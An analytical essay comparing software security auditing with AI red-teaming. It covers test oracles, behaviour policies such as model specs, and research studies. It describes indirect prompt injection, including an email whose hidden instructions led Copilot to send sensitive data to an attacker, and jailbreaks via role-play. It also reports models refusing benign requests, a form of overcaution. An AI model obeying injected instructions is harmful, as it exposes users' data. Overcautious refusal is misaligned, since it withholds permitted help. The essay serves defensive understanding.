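# Which software security expertise transfers to red-teaming AI models

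## How does red-teaming a model differ from auditing software?

AI red teaming means trying to make an AI model or system fail or cause harm so that its developers can fix the failure. The name and some of the methods come from computer security. Security professionals have decades of practice at finding flaws in software, so they seem a natural choice for finding flaws in chatbots and AI agents too.

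Programmers write ordinary software line by line, so an auditor can read it. Developers produce a language model's behaviour through a training process that adjusts an enormous set of numbers, the model's weights, until the network generates the kind of text they want. The resulting model has no lines of code that spell out its behaviour for a red-teamer to read. The developers also know only partly what they want. They can write down that an assistant should be helpful and should not assist a poisoner, but they can't write down the right response to every conversation.

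### Three jobs

In a code audit, people review a program's source code and design to find security flaws. The auditor starts with the code and, if available, design documents and developers who will answer questions. OWASP's *Code Review Guide*, a 2017 manual from a non-profit that publishes security guidance, describes the task as verifying that the right security controls are present, that they work as intended, and that the program invokes them in the right places. Much of the work is tracing an input that an outsider controls, such as the text in a search box, through the program to wherever it has an effect. If the text ends up unchecked inside a database command, an attacker can type a command into the search box and the database will run it, a flaw called SQL injection. Having found one case, the auditor knows the cause and can search the rest of the code for the same mistake. The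 client gets a list of flaws with their causes and remedies.

A penetration test is an authorised attempt to break into a running system within an agreed scope. Under the 2008 *Technical Guide to Information Security Testing and Assessment* from NIST, the US standards agency, testers who play an outside attacker receive little more than a range of network addresses, while those who play a malicious insider get some access and whatever an employee would know. They plan, gather information, attack and report, and they gather more information whenever an attack opens up a new part of the network. They usually look for a combination of weaknesses that gives more access than any single one would. Their report describes the vulnerabilities, rates the risk and advises on fixes.

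OWASP's rule of thumb is that a penetration test should find little or nothing new in code that has already had a proper security review. Many real reviews presumably fall short of that, but with ordinary software, a careful enough reader can at least hope to find the flaws before an attacker does. It is hard to imagine a comparable rule for a language model.

An AI red teamer usually starts with a working model or product and a way to send it inputs. In *Red-Teaming for Generative AI*, Feffer, Sinha and colleagues (2024) looked at six exercises from the early years of chatbots and found that testers mostly worked through a programming interface, though some experts got versions without the safety guardrails. Microsoft's red team had covered more than 100 AI products by October 2024. According to *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025),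 the team begins with the harm that could follow from a product's use and works backwards to the ways someone, not necessarily an attacker, could cause it. In one operation, the testers played ordinary users of an image generator. They asked for pictures of people such as secretaries and bosses without specifying anyone's gender, ran each request 50 times and labelled the results by hand. This bears little resemblance to penetration testing, although other operations by the same team looked for conventional security holes.

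Microsoft's red team reports the risks it finds, and product teams devise the fixes. A harmful output is often a less definite finding than one from a software audit. Bullwinkel and colleagues point out that when a prompt produces a harmful output, testers may not know how often it will do so again, why it worked, or which other prompts would have the same effect, and people can disagree about whether the output was harmful. Conventional vulnerabilities are usually reproducible and explainable, and their severity is fairly easy to judge.

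### Where the name came from

In the early nineteenth century the Prussian army adopted a war game in which blue pieces stood for Prussia and red for the enemy, according to *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta, 2025). American simulations during the Cold War kept the colours, with red for the Soviet Union. The paper credits the National Security Agency with the first red teams for computer systems, in the 1980s, but the practice began earlier under another name. In 1971 the US Air Force hired James Anderson to run "tiger teams" against the Multics operating system, according to The CyberWire's *First principles red team blue team operations*, which treats his 1972 report as the basis of penetration testing to this day. AI developers later borrowed the term "red team" from security. In August 2023 the White House co-hosted a contest at DEF CON, a hacker conference,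 where thousands of people signed up to get eight language models to misbehave, for instance by giving a wrong answer to a maths problem or revealing a fake credit card number.

Some security experts objected to calling this red teaming. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, reported in 2023 that they considered prompting a chatbot closer to boundary or stress testing, where a tester pushes a product to its limits to see where it fails. A red team in the security sense emulates a real adversary who is trying to get in or do damage. The objection has some force, because a person who types at a chatbot until it swears isn't emulating any particular adversary, and testing only by typing will miss theft of the model or tampering with its training data. But typing probably took over because anyone could do it. Inie, Stray and Derczynski (2023), in *Summon a Demon and Bind It*, interviewed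 28 people who were attacking language models in the winter of 2022–23, and observe that earlier targets, such as a locked phone, demanded specialised knowledge, whereas people could attack a chatbot in ordinary language.

Official definitions have tended to be broad. The Frontier Model Forum (2023), an industry body that the large AI companies set up, included flaws in data, infrastructure and applications as well as in model outputs. A US executive order of the same year, since revoked, listed "unforeseen or undesirable system behaviors" among the things to look for, which Feffer and colleagues found too vague to build a rule on. They also found no consensus among practitioners about scope, method or what counts as success, so two people who call themselves AI red teamers may do very different work.

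### An assistant that summarises email

Bullwinkel and colleagues explain their method with an assistant that summarises a user's email, and the same product is useful for comparing the jobs. It has two layers. The model is the trained network, which takes in text and produces text. The system is the model plus the software, data, tools and filters around it. An auditor with full access could read a good deal of the system:

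- the source code that fetches messages, assembles the model's input and displays its output;
- the permissions, meaning which mailboxes and folders the assistant can open, on whose authority, and whether it can also send or delete;
- the data flows, such as where the text of a message goes, who keeps a copy, and whether a summary can contain links to outside sites;
- the settings of any filters, and the standing instructions that the operator places ahead of each request.

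The rest of the assistant's behaviour exists only as trained weights. That includes whether it treats a sentence in an email as material to summarise or an instruction to follow, what it leaves out of a summary, which requests it refuses, and how it handles a message in Welsh. An auditor who opens the weights file will find numbers. *From Firewalls to Frontiers* (Sinha, Grimes and colleagues, 2025) notes that programmers design source code for people to understand, whereas most understanding of a model comes from observing its inputs and outputs. The paper adds that some ordinary software is opaque too, such as programs that reach the tester only in compiled form, so security people have some practice at testing software without readable source code.

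Testing is white-box when the tester has full knowledge of a system's internals, black-box when the tester has none, and grey-box in between. NIST (2025) applies these terms to machine learning in its catalogue of attacks, where a white-box attacker knows the training data and the model's architecture and settings, while a black-box attacker may only be able to send queries. In the email assistant, white-box access to the software gives a tester something close to an explanation of what it does, but white-box access to the model gives the tester material to compute with, which can be powerful but which a person can't simply read.

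Safeguards are all the measures meant to stop harmful use of a model: training it to refuse, filtering inputs and outputs, monitoring, and banning accounts. A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to do what its safeguards should prevent, as when the assistant's own user gets it to draft a convincing fraud. A universal jailbreak works across many forbidden requests.

Prompt injection usually has a different victim. In this attack, someone places instructions in a model's input that override those of its operator or user. The injection is indirect when the attacker hides the instructions in content the model reads during a task. In the example from Bullwinkel and colleagues, a scammer sends the user an email with hidden instructions that cause the assistant to include a malicious link in its output. The user, who has done nothing wrong, may never notice.

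Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant with access to people's email, has had a fault in each layer. In January 2026 customers noticed that Copilot Chat was using emails their organisations had labelled confidential, despite a policy that should have blocked it. Microsoft attributed this to a "code issue" affecting the Sent Items and Drafts folders, according to Office 365 IT Pros' *Code Error Allowed Copilot Chat to Expose Confidential Information* (2026), and items in other folders appeared unaffected. TechRadar's *Microsoft admits an Office bug exposed confidential user emails to Copilot* dates the start of the fix to early February. Microsoft's description is brief, but a control that fails for only two folders looks like one that the program did not invoke everywhere it should have. Someone could plausibly have found that by reading the source code.

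The other fault was an indirect prompt injection, which *EchoLeak* (2025) analyses. An outsider sent an employee a text-only email containing hidden instructions. When the employee later asked Copilot for sensitive information, those instructions could cause the assistant to pass it to the attacker without the employee clicking on anything. Copilot already had a classifier to detect such instructions, a filter on its output and restrictions in the browser. Reading Copilot's code would not have revealed the behaviour, because no line directed the assistant to obey the email. But the data got out through ordinary software, and an auditor could have traced that route.

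NIST attributes prompt injection to the fact that a language model receives data and instructions through the same channel, and compares this to the flaw behind SQL injection. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection*, published in December 2025 by the NCSC, Britain's cyber security agency, accepts only part of the comparison. A programmer can prevent SQL injection by sending the command and the user's text to the database separately. A language model doesn't inherently distinguish instructions from data, because it receives both as text and predicts what comes next. The NCSC therefore thinks it very possible that nobody will ever fully fix prompt injection.

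### A bundle of skills

An auditor new to the email assistant would therefore find its weakest point quickly by asking, out of habit, where untrusted text goes, but their usual fix wouldn't work there. To find out how often an attack succeeds, they would also have to try it many times and count the successes, which is more like running an experiment than reviewing a document.

People in the field disagree about how much these differences matter. Sinha and colleagues argue that AI red teaming is a specialised branch of cyber red teaming and that the two communities should merge. They draw on a review of 99 papers on AI red teams and 69 on conventional ones. All the AI papers involved an attack on an AI component, and none reported scanning a system or exploiting a conventional flaw. No paper on conventional red teams described an attack on an AI component. The separation is probably smaller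 in practice than in published papers, since Microsoft's team does both kinds of work. Sinha and colleagues also describe and reject an opposing view, that AI differs in kind from software and that treating AI red teaming as cybersecurity would impose the wrong structure on a field that is still changing fast.

Their main reply is that attackers take the easiest way in, whether the weakness lies in the AI or in the software. That is surely right, and it means a team defending the email assistant needs both kinds of knowledge, but it doesn't show whether a person who has one kind will be any good at the other.

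Auditing software combines several skills, so it is easier to settle whether each one transfers to red-teaming models than whether security expertise transfers as a whole. Auditors read code, work out what the designers intended, trace inputs, imagine attackers, recognise flaws, judge how serious they are, and write them up so that others can fix them. Each of these skills might transfer unchanged, need adapting, or fail to transfer, and there is no reason to expect the same answer for all. The skills most at risk of not transferring are those that depend on a design the auditor can look up.

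## Which parts of an auditor's skill depend on knowing the design?

Knowing a program's design can mean knowing how its programmers built it or knowing what its owner wants it to do. An auditor who has the source code but no documents can work out how the program was built, given enough time, but has to guess at some of what the owner wants. A tester who has a requirements document but no code knows what the program should do and has to guess how it works inside. People who test language models are usually closer to the tester's position than the auditor's.

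Reverse engineers regularly start with neither source code nor documents. They work out what a program does from its compiled form, usually to find vulnerabilities or understand malware. Studying how they work is a good way to find which parts of an auditor's skill don't depend on documents.

### Working without documents

In *An Observational Investigation of Reverse Engineers' Processes* (2019), Votipka, Rabin and colleagues watched 16 reverse engineers with at least three years' experience. Each chose a program they had recently reverse-engineered and went through the work again, almost always on a shared screen, while an interviewer asked about their decisions. Two had started with a short description of the program, and seven had an idea from experience of what it probably did, but none had known anything about its internal organisation.

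They began by getting an overview. Fifteen of the 16 listed the pieces of text in the program and the standard functions it called, and seven ran it to see what happened. One man started an application and saw a pop-up message that the free version had limited features. He searched the code for the words in the pop-up because he expected to find the licence check nearby.

Next they skimmed the parts that looked promising, searching for what the researchers call beacons, recognisable patterns that let a reader guess what a piece of code does without following every line. One malware analyst saw that a program tried to connect to the web addresses of Microsoft, Google and Bing, and concluded that it was checking for an internet connection.

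Once they had a specific question, they set up a small experiment. Thirteen ran the program under chosen conditions to see whether it behaved as they expected. Another approach was to compare the program with a second one that ought to behave identically. One analyst suspected that some malware used Blowfish, a published encryption method, so he ran the malware and a public version of Blowfish on the same file of zeros to see whether the results matched. People used the answers to form better questions, went back to skimming, and repeated the process until they had what they wanted.

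The researchers never saw anyone read more than 50 lines of code one at a time, and people read line by line mainly when the code was simple or the program was hard to run. Mantovani (2022) suspected that experts waste less time than other people on the parts that don't matter, rather than reading code faster.

Reverse engineers rely on experience to know which parts of a program matter. Fifteen of the 16 formed their ideas about what the code did, or where it might be vulnerable, by recognising similarities to things they had seen before. One was examining a router's software and guessed from a function's name that several processes were sending each other messages. He had seen this arrangement in other routers, so he inferred that anything able to send such a message could attack the process that received it. People who recognised nothing fell back on crude rules, such as starting with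 the largest function. Votipka and colleagues had earlier interviewed 25 hackers and software testers and found the same heavy reliance on experience. They compare it to how firefighters judge a fire by its resemblance to previous ones.

Reverse engineers can manage without knowing a particular program's design because they know how people design programs in general. One participant used a decompiler, a tool that turns compiled code back into something more readable, and could usually spot its mistakes because "in programming, no one does anything all that odd." He could rely on this because programmers reuse the same libraries and give functions sensible names, and compilers leave standard traces. Training a language model leaves no such conventions to rely on, at least not in the weights. Making and testing guesses therefore seems to transfer better than the beacons that prompt them.

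Managing without a design is also slow. Developers who maintain a program usually know which part to look at, and can consult documents or ask whoever wrote it. The reverse engineers in Votipka's study had spent from several hours to weeks on the programs they demonstrated. Henry (2020), in *Exploring Provenance Needs in Software Reverse Engineering*, found that experienced practitioners had trouble keeping track of their hypotheses and organising their results. Votipka's participants chose which program to show, so the study probably favours cases that went well. This makes it weak evidence of how often experts succeed, though it is still good evidence of how they work.

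### Coding bugs and design flaws

Whether an auditor needs the design also depends on the type of flaw. A coding bug is a mistake in the code, such as a buffer overflow, where a program writes more data into a block of memory than the block can hold. A design flaw is a problem with the architecture, so the program can be insecure even if its programmers followed the design perfectly. A 2013 paper, *A comparison of the efficiency and effectiveness of vulnerability discovery techniques*, gives the example of a system that doesn't check users' identities where it needs to. The security researcher Gary McGraw thinks the two types are about equally common.

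An auditor can recognise many coding bugs without knowing what the program is for. A buffer overflow is a mistake whether the program is a game or a banking system. To illustrate what a hypothesis is, Votipka and colleagues describe a reverse engineer who notices a function known for copying text without checking its length, suspects an overflow, and then checks whether an outsider's input can reach that point. The reverse engineer needs to know the programming language and find a path through the code, but doesn't need to know what the owner wanted.

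Design flaws need a different approach. Masaryk University's course slides *Security Code Review* (2019) base their method on *The Art of Software Security Assessment*, a textbook by Mark Dowd, John McDonald and Justin Schuh. The auditor first reviews the architecture for questionable design choices, then reads the code to see how well the programmers implemented the architecture. The auditor can check the code against the architecture, but can check the architecture only against some idea of what the system should achieve. Teaching material from the University of Wisconsin likens an in-depth assessment of finished software to the threat modelling a designer does at the start, working out who might attack, what they want and what they could reach.

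Miller, Wheeler and colleagues (2009) give two examples of software that worked as its designers intended and was still insecure. A website for workplace drug tests let users swap results by changing the name attached to them. A woman with a very common surname entered it on an online tax service to find her tax return, and got the returns of many other people with that surname, along with their social security and bank account numbers.

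The customer found the tax site's flaw by accident. An auditor who compared the site's code with its design might have found no discrepancy. It would have been more useful to ask whether a surname is enough to identify a taxpayer, which takes hardly any technical knowledge to answer.

It can be hard to tell whether a flaw comes from the code or the design. If a program lets the wrong person see a record, a programmer may have left out a check that the design called for, or the designer may never have thought of one. The program behaves the same way in both cases, so only someone who knows the design can tell which happened. The remedy depends on the answer, because a programmer can add a forgotten check in an afternoon, while a rule missing from the design may affect the whole system.

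### Testing the same software with and without the source

If source code shows an auditor things that are hard to see from outside, then reading a program's code and testing it from outside should reveal different flaws. Finifter and Wagner's *Exploring the Relationship Between Web Application Development Tools and Security* (2011) compared the two methods on nine versions of the same website, where members take a personality test and look for people to meet. Nine professional teams had each been given 30 hours to build a version. Finifter read the source code of all nine, spending about 1.5 to 4.25 hours on each, and confirmed every suspected flaw by exploiting it. The researchers then ran a commercial attack tool against the websites without giving it the code.

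Reading the code uncovered 71 flaws and the attack tool found 39. Only 19 of the 91 different flaws appeared on both lists, and 18 of those came from one website that had no protection against cross-site scripting, an attack that gets a malicious script to run in other visitors' browsers. On the other eight websites, the two methods found 58 different flaws, only one of which appeared on both lists.

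Finifter did clearly better than the tool at finding ways around the login and access rules. He was also the only one to find weaknesses that affected a whole website, such as insecure password storage, which an outsider can't easily see. The tool found more SQL injection and more reflected cross-site scripting, in which the site's response includes a script sent in the request. Of the 20 flaws that Finifter missed, eight resembled ones he had caught elsewhere in the same website, so he presumably knew what to look for and overlooked them. Another eight were in ready-made components whose code he hadn't read. Even with the source code, a reviewer can miss flaws by getting tired or by leaving some of the code unread.

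*Improving the Security of Electronic Health Record Systems* (Austin, 2011) compared four methods on Tolven and OpenEMR, two medical records systems. *Do I really need all this work to find vulnerabilities?* (Elder, Zahan and colleagues, 2022) repeated the comparison on OpenMRS, a medical records system with almost four million lines of code.

| Method | What the tester or tool had besides the running system | Flaws in Tolven and OpenEMR (2011) | Flaws in OpenMRS (2022) |
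|---|---|---|---|
| Automated scan of the code | Source code | 1,371 | 823 |
| Automated attack | Nothing | 732 | 23 |
| People exploring freely | Their experience | 12 | 185 |
| People following written tests | Requirements (2011) or a general security standard (2022) | 100 | 37 |

The scan and the other methods again found very few of the same flaws. Of the 1,371 flaws that the scan found in 2011, people exploring freely found five, the automated attack found five and people following written tests found six. In 2022 the scan found 823 flaws, and the other methods found only one of them, an error page that revealed information about the system.

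The raw totals are less informative. In OpenEMR, 984 of the scan's findings were SQL injection flaws, and they all went through one custom routine that didn't check its input properly. Someone who understood how the system worked might reasonably count them as one flaw. The overlap may also be small partly because it is hard to match a fault seen on a web page to a particular line of code.

The 2011 comparison included 137 security tests that two other researchers had written from plain-English requirements for a medical records system. None of the tests required the source code. Of the 100 failures, 83 were design flaws, while people exploring on instinct found one design flaw in 45 hours. In most of the 83, the system had failed to record something in its audit log, which tracks who did what. A missing log entry is almost impossible to notice by exploring, because nothing visible happens,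 so a tester has to know that the entry should exist.

Elder and colleagues got a different result. People exploring freely found five times as many flaws as people following written tests, found them about three times as fast, and found more severe ones. One likely reason is that the 2022 tests came from a general standard for web applications, not from the requirements of a medical records system. The researchers also drew data from a graduate security course. But the written tests revealed flaws in nine of OWASP's ten main risk categories, compared with seven for each of the other methods. A list of expectations seems to make testers look in places they would otherwise ignore, without helping them much in places they already understand intuitively.

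Requirements can also mislead. Austin examined the tests that an American certification body used for medical records systems. Of the 286 criteria, 46 were on security, mostly about features such as passwords and encryption. They checked whether a system had the features it should, not what else an attacker could make it do. A system could pass them all and still contain common coding bugs of the kind that Austin and his colleagues exploited in the two systems they tried.

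None of these studies gave the same people the same software with and without the design. Finifter and Wagner compared a person who had the source code with a tool that didn't, while in the later studies the people worked without the code and a tool had it. So we can't tell from the results how much an individual tester gains from access. The tools have also changed, with about 98% of the scan's warnings correct in 2022, compared with at most 26% in the earlier work. The studies are fairly good evidence that testers with different information find different flaws, and that one type of access can't be relied on to make up for another.

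People also don't always rely on the source code when they have it. In *Vulnerability Discovery Strategies Used in Software Projects*, Bhuiyan, Rahman and Morrison (2020) studied bug reports from five projects whose code is largely public. In Eclipse and OpenStack, the most common way of finding vulnerabilities was to inspect source code and logs. In Chrome, Mozilla and PHP, it was to construct a malicious file, such as a video or certificate, and see what the program did with it. People testing a browser could have started with the code, but evidently many found it easier to attack the running program.

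### An invoice that anyone can export

Suppose a company's website lets customers export their invoices as PDFs. The browser sends an invoice number, and the export function confirms that the customer has logged in, then returns the invoice with that number. It never checks who owns the invoice, so any customer can get any other customer's invoice by changing the number.

An auditor with the source code would follow the invoice number from the browser to the database and see that nothing compares the invoice's owner with the person asking. If the function that displays invoices on screen does make this comparison, the auditor can be almost certain that a programmer forgot it here. This mistake is common. Finifter and Wagner found that for 30 of the 91 flaws in the nine websites they studied, the programmers had used the right protection correctly elsewhere in the same program. The auditor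 can also find and check every other place in the code that fetches an invoice.

But if none of the functions made the comparison, the code would be consistent, and the website could conceivably serve a single accounts department whose staff may all see everything. The auditor would probably still report the problem, because invoices are usually private in the auditor's experience, and ask the developers to confirm it.

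A tester with only the documents might read that customers may see only their own invoices. They would create two accounts and use one to request the other's invoice. If they get it, they have found the flaw and can cite the rule it violates. But they don't know the cause, so they have to test the "email me a copy" button separately. A tester who follows the documents too literally may also miss the flaw if the requirements cover viewing invoices but not exporting them.

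A tester with neither can export one of their own invoices, notice the number in the request and try the next one, which is a well-known trick. When a stranger's invoice arrives, they hardly need a document to know that something is wrong, because almost everyone knows that businesses don't show customers each other's bills. If the website uses long random codes instead of consecutive numbers, the tester can use the same approach but will need a second account to get a valid code.

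An automated tool that only looks for signs of technical failure is the most likely to miss this flaw. It requests an invoice and receives a well-formed one, with no error message or garbled text. Finifter and Wagner found no development tools that prevented this type of flaw automatically. They called it fundamentally different from the others they studied because preventing it requires someone to set a correct policy on who may see what.

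The policy is easy to guess when the case is simple. But suppose some customers share an outside accountant, who has their own account and can export invoices for every client. Should the accountant be able to export invoices from before a client hired them, or those of a client who left last week? Any of the three testers could discover what the website does, and the auditor with the source code could describe it exactly. But none of them can call that behavior a flaw unless the documents cover the case or somebody at the company knows the answer.

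So source code helps an auditor explain the export function's behaviour and find other functions with the same fault, but the auditor needs another basis for judging the behaviour wrong, such as a written rule, a neighbouring function that works correctly, or ordinary knowledge of how businesses work. Experienced auditors switch between these so easily that they may not notice which one they are using.

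### What each skill needs

Tracing data depends most on being able to read how a system works. Without the code, a tester can change an input and watch the output, which may show that the two are connected but not how the data got from one to the other. Reverse engineers solve this by recovering the code in some readable form, but if that isn't possible, testers can only experiment.

Mapping entry points, the places where an outsider's data can get in, depends less on knowing the design. A tester can find the obvious ones by using the product and guess at others from experience with similar products. On the invoice website, they would find the export button but might miss a forgotten programming interface that the company's old mobile app used. An auditor could look that interface up.

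An auditor has to know an assumption to spot a violation of it. Sometimes the auditor can infer it from the code, as when nine functions check something and a tenth doesn't. Sometimes it is one that everybody shares. The remaining cases depend on rules specific to one organisation, and even 20 years' experience helps little if the auditor hasn't read them.

Penetration testers routinely chain weaknesses without a diagram of the system, though a diagram would make the combinations easier to see. For example, if invoice numbers are consecutive and the website doesn't limit how many invoices a customer can export, one missing access check lets an attacker download every invoice. If the invoices also show email addresses and recent purchases, a fraudster can send every customer a convincing demand for payment.

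To judge how serious this is, the auditor needs to know what the invoices contain and who would be hurt by a leak. A leaked bill for office chairs is embarrassing, but one from a psychiatric clinic could ruin someone's life. Reading the code more carefully won't tell the auditor how much harm a leak would do, because the export function may be identical in both cases.

| Skill | General knowledge it draws on | Knowledge of the particular system it needs | What a tester can do without the design |
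|---|---|---|---|
| Mapping entry points | Where similar products accept input | A full list of inputs, connections and permissions | Find the visible ones and guess at others |
| Tracing data | How programs usually pass data around | Readable code, original or recovered | Compare inputs with outputs |
| Spotting violated assumptions | What designers tend to take for granted | What the system should allow, and for whom | Catch breaches of common sense, but miss breaches of local rules |
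| Recognising known flaw patterns | Earlier flaws and the signs that gave them away | Very little, if the system resembles earlier ones | Nearly as much as with it |
| Forming and testing hypotheses | Experience to suggest a guess, and the habit of checking it | Some idea of what result to expect | Work the same way, but more slowly |
| Chaining weaknesses | What attackers do with partial access | Which parts connect, and what each can reach | Learn the connections by breaking in step by step |
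| Judging severity | What attackers want and what past incidents cost | What the system is for, what it holds and who depends on it | Give a rough rating that the owner may have to correct |

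## What counts as a flaw when the specification is incomplete?

An auditor who finds that customers can export each other's invoices can cite the rule the website breaks, or ask the company what the rule is. People who test language models often find behaviour that no rule covers, because the developer never thought of the case. They have to decide what the model should have done before they can call its behaviour a flaw.

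In software testing, a test oracle is any means of judging whether a result is right or wrong. A written requirement is one. Another is a second program that should behave identically. A reverse engineer in Votipka's study, for example, used the public version of Blowfish to check his guess about some malware. A crash also works, since hardly any program is supposed to crash. The oracle problem arises when no such check exists or when using it is impractical. This problem predates chatbots. For example, people who write a program to simulate the climate in 2100 can't compare its output with the right answer.

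The email assistant has this problem whenever the quality of its output depends on judgement. If it summarizes a 40-message thread and leaves out a colleague's doubts about a contract, it may have failed, or it may have done what a summary should do. If a landlord asks it for a firm letter to a tenant and the draft mentions eviction, a tester can't show from the draft alone that this is a flaw. They also need some rule about how threatening a letter may be.

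Other failures are easy to recognise. If hidden instructions in an email get the assistant to send a stranger the user's password, that is clearly a failure, even without a policy document that says so. The same was true when contestants at DEF CON in 2023 got a model to reveal a fake credit card number. Attacks that steal data or take over an account usually have an obvious test of success, so security people can judge them much as they always have. The oracle problem is worst when the harm lies in what the model writes.

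### After a harmful output

Bullwinkel and colleagues are unsure how often a harmful output will recur, why it happened and whether it really counts as harm. None of these doubts applies to the faulty invoice website. It returns the wrong invoice every time, an auditor can point to the cause in the code, and almost everyone agrees that it shouldn't do this.

A language model usually picks its words partly at random, so a prompt that succeeds once may get a refusal the next time. Finding out why a prompt succeeded is even harder. When a tester gets past a refusal by setting up a role-play, the cause could be the role-play, the polite tone or a single word. The tester can vary the prompt and watch what changes, as a reverse engineer would, but can't then confirm the cause by reading the responsible lines of code. This also makes a repair hard to trust, because the developer may have blocked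 one wording without fixing the weakness that made it work.

Bullwinkel and colleagues want detailed policy that defines harm across a wide range of situations, but sometimes nobody has written it. Microsoft's testers have played chatbot users in distress, including one who had lost a loved one and one who expressed an intention to self-harm. They had no requirements document to check the replies against, so they began working with experts in psychology, sociology and medicine to write guidelines that include examples of acceptable and risky replies. The testers were building their own test oracle, a standard for judging outputs, and most of the knowledge in it came from outside security.

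Ordinary software can raise each of these doubts too. Some bugs appear only when two events coincide, and people often argue about severity ratings. An experienced security tester will have met all three doubts, though probably not often at the same time.

### Rules that developers have written down

Some developers publish a partial specification for their language models, called a behaviour policy, which describes in ordinary language how the models should behave. The best-known are OpenAI's Model Spec, first published in 2024, and Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models.

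OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains how the first of these works. A small set of hard rules, mostly prohibitions, covers risks such as catastrophes and direct physical harm, and neither users nor the developers who build on the model can override them. A larger set of defaults covers things like tone and applies until somebody asks for something else. A "chain of command" ranks instructions by who gave them, so that the model can resolve conflicts. A chatbot that insults its user has normally broken a default, but if the user asked to be roasted, the insult is correct behavior. A tester therefore needs to know what came before the insult to judge it.

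The Spec also includes worked examples, one of which has a user asking for a business plan for a tobacco company. OpenAI wants the model to write the plan, and counts it as a violation if the model first insists on an ethical justification for the business. A tester who gets a lecture instead of a plan can cite this example almost as an auditor would cite a requirement. OpenAI argues that a public target helps people tell whether a behaviour is a bug or a feature, and it clearly does in cases like this one.

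The current version of the Model Spec dates from 29 October 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* presents it as a reorganisation around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), care includes attending to the circumstances of the people affected and following relevant social and professional norms. It would be hard to prove that a model had failed to do this. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the new text with the old and found the chain of command fundamentally unchanged. His main criticism is that many of the new examples have obvious answers, so they don't show what OpenAI wants in difficult cases, where testers need the most help.

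The standard also keeps changing. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* record four updates to the Spec between September 2025 and August 2026, and a fifth followed in October. Mowshowitz noticed that the fifth moved the principle that a model should control and communicate the side effects of its actions from the top level of authority to one that users can explicitly override. The change may matter little in practice, but the same action by an AI agent could break the rules in one edition and not in the next. OpenAI also tries to write the Spec up to three months ahead of what its models do, so when a model departs from it, OpenAI may already know and not yet have trained the model to comply.

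Anthropic published the current version of its constitution for Claude in January 2026. University of Oxford professor Yuval Shany describes it as an 84-page document with some hard constraints, which are actions Claude should never take, and many considerations for Claude to weigh in other decisions. *Anthropic Publishes New Claude AI Constitution* (Azar, 2026) reports a shift from rigid rules to reasoning from principles. According to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic releases new AI ‘constitution’ for Claude* (2026), Anthropic rewrote the document partly because Claude struggled to apply the earlier guidelines to new situations.

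A principle covers many more situations than a rule does, but testers have a harder time proving that a model has violated a principle. If Claude helped someone make a biological weapon, there would be little dispute that it had broken a hard constraint. But a tester who reported that Claude gave a grieving user unwise advice would have to argue why the advice was unwise.

Anthropic and OpenAI both limit what their documents cover. Anthropic's *Claude’s Constitution* is the final authority on how the company wants Claude to behave, but Anthropic wrote it for its general-access models and acknowledges that some specialised ones don't fully fit it. OpenAI says its Model Spec covers only the model, not the whole product, which also has monitoring, memory and other layers. OpenAI also leaves some internal policy distinctions out of the Spec, so an outside tester may be working from less detailed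 rules than the company's own staff.

### Looking for flaws in the rules

A behaviour policy is a poor oracle if it supports two answers to the same question, or none. Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025), in *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, looked for such cases in a 2025 version of OpenAI's Model Spec. They drew random pairs from a list of 3,307 values that earlier research had observed in Claude's conversations, and had language models write requests in which the two values conflict. In one request, a user about to address a company's board wants a paragraph promising, without caveats, that moving to the cloud will halve IT costs.

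The researchers gave 12 models from four companies more than 300,000 such requests and scored each answer by how strongly it favoured each of the two values. The models' answers differed substantially on more than 70,000 of the requests. These differences alone don't show that anything is wrong, because Google and OpenAI may want different things from their models.

A second test used only five OpenAI models, all meant to follow the same Spec. Three models, including one of the five under test, read the whole Spec and decided by majority vote whether each answer complied. All five models failed to comply on 1.1% of a random sample of 1,000 requests, and on 5.1% of a sample of requests that had divided the OpenAI models. If five quite different answers all break the rules, there may be no answer that complies. Zhang and colleagues found that this was sometimes true. The Spec told models to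 assume that users have good intentions and also to avoid giving dangerous help. When a request could have come from a legitimate researcher or from someone planning harm, answering and refusing each broke one of these principles.

They also found gaps in the Spec. In one case, a user in a dangerous area wanted to build tools for self-defence. All five models rightly declined to explain how to make a gun from household items, but only some suggested safer ways for the user to protect themselves. Every answer passed because nothing in the Spec made it worse to refuse without offering an alternative.

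The three judges often disagreed. Across 5,000 answers, Claude 4 Sonnet flagged 48.1% as problematic, Gemini 2.5 Pro 36.5% and o3 35.5%, and each pair of judges agreed on 68% to 77% of the answers. In one disagreement that two human reviewers could easily have had, the answer gave a parent a home-school science curriculum without evolution or climate change, as requested. o3 accepted it because it contained nothing false, but Claude objected that leaving out two well-established theories was itself inaccurate.

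The researchers designed the requests to provoke conflict, so the percentages don't show how often gaps come up in ordinary conversations. It is also hard to tell a bad rule from bad training. All five models refused to write an essay arguing that vaccines do more harm than good, and Zhang and colleagues treat this as a sign of tension within the Spec, under which no topic was off limits. But the rule may have been clear enough, and OpenAI may have trained all five models to be too cautious. OpenAI has revised the Spec several times since, so some of the conflicts may be gone. I doubt they all are, because a document in ordinary language meant to cover every conversation will always leave some cases unresolved.

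*Mind the Gap*, a 2026 paper on models' stated and revealed preferences, describes how principles that conflict or don't cover a case leave the decision to the annotators and algorithms that rank a model's answers during training. The model therefore learns, in effect, some rules that nobody wrote down, so a tester can't look them up.

### A contest judged against a model card

*To Err is AI* (McGregor, Ettinger and colleagues, 2024) describes a contest at DEF CON in August 2024 that used a model's own documentation as the oracle, the standard for judging whether a behaviour was a flaw. The target was OLMo, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, paired with WildGuard, a second model that screened out harmful requests and answers. A flaw meant unexpected behaviour outside the model's stated intent and scope. Nobody can show that a model violates an intention its developer never stated,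 so the organisers prepared a new model card, a document that sets out what a model is for and how well it performs, and made its claims deliberately lofty. Over two days, 495 people produced 200 reports, and a panel paid $7,400 in bounties.

The panel sent most reports back at the first stage, most often because they showed one example of a known type of failure rather than a systematic flaw. This must have surprised people from ordinary security, where one working exploit is enough to prove that an access check is missing. People expect a language model to fail sometimes, so one harmful answer might only reflect its normal failure rate.

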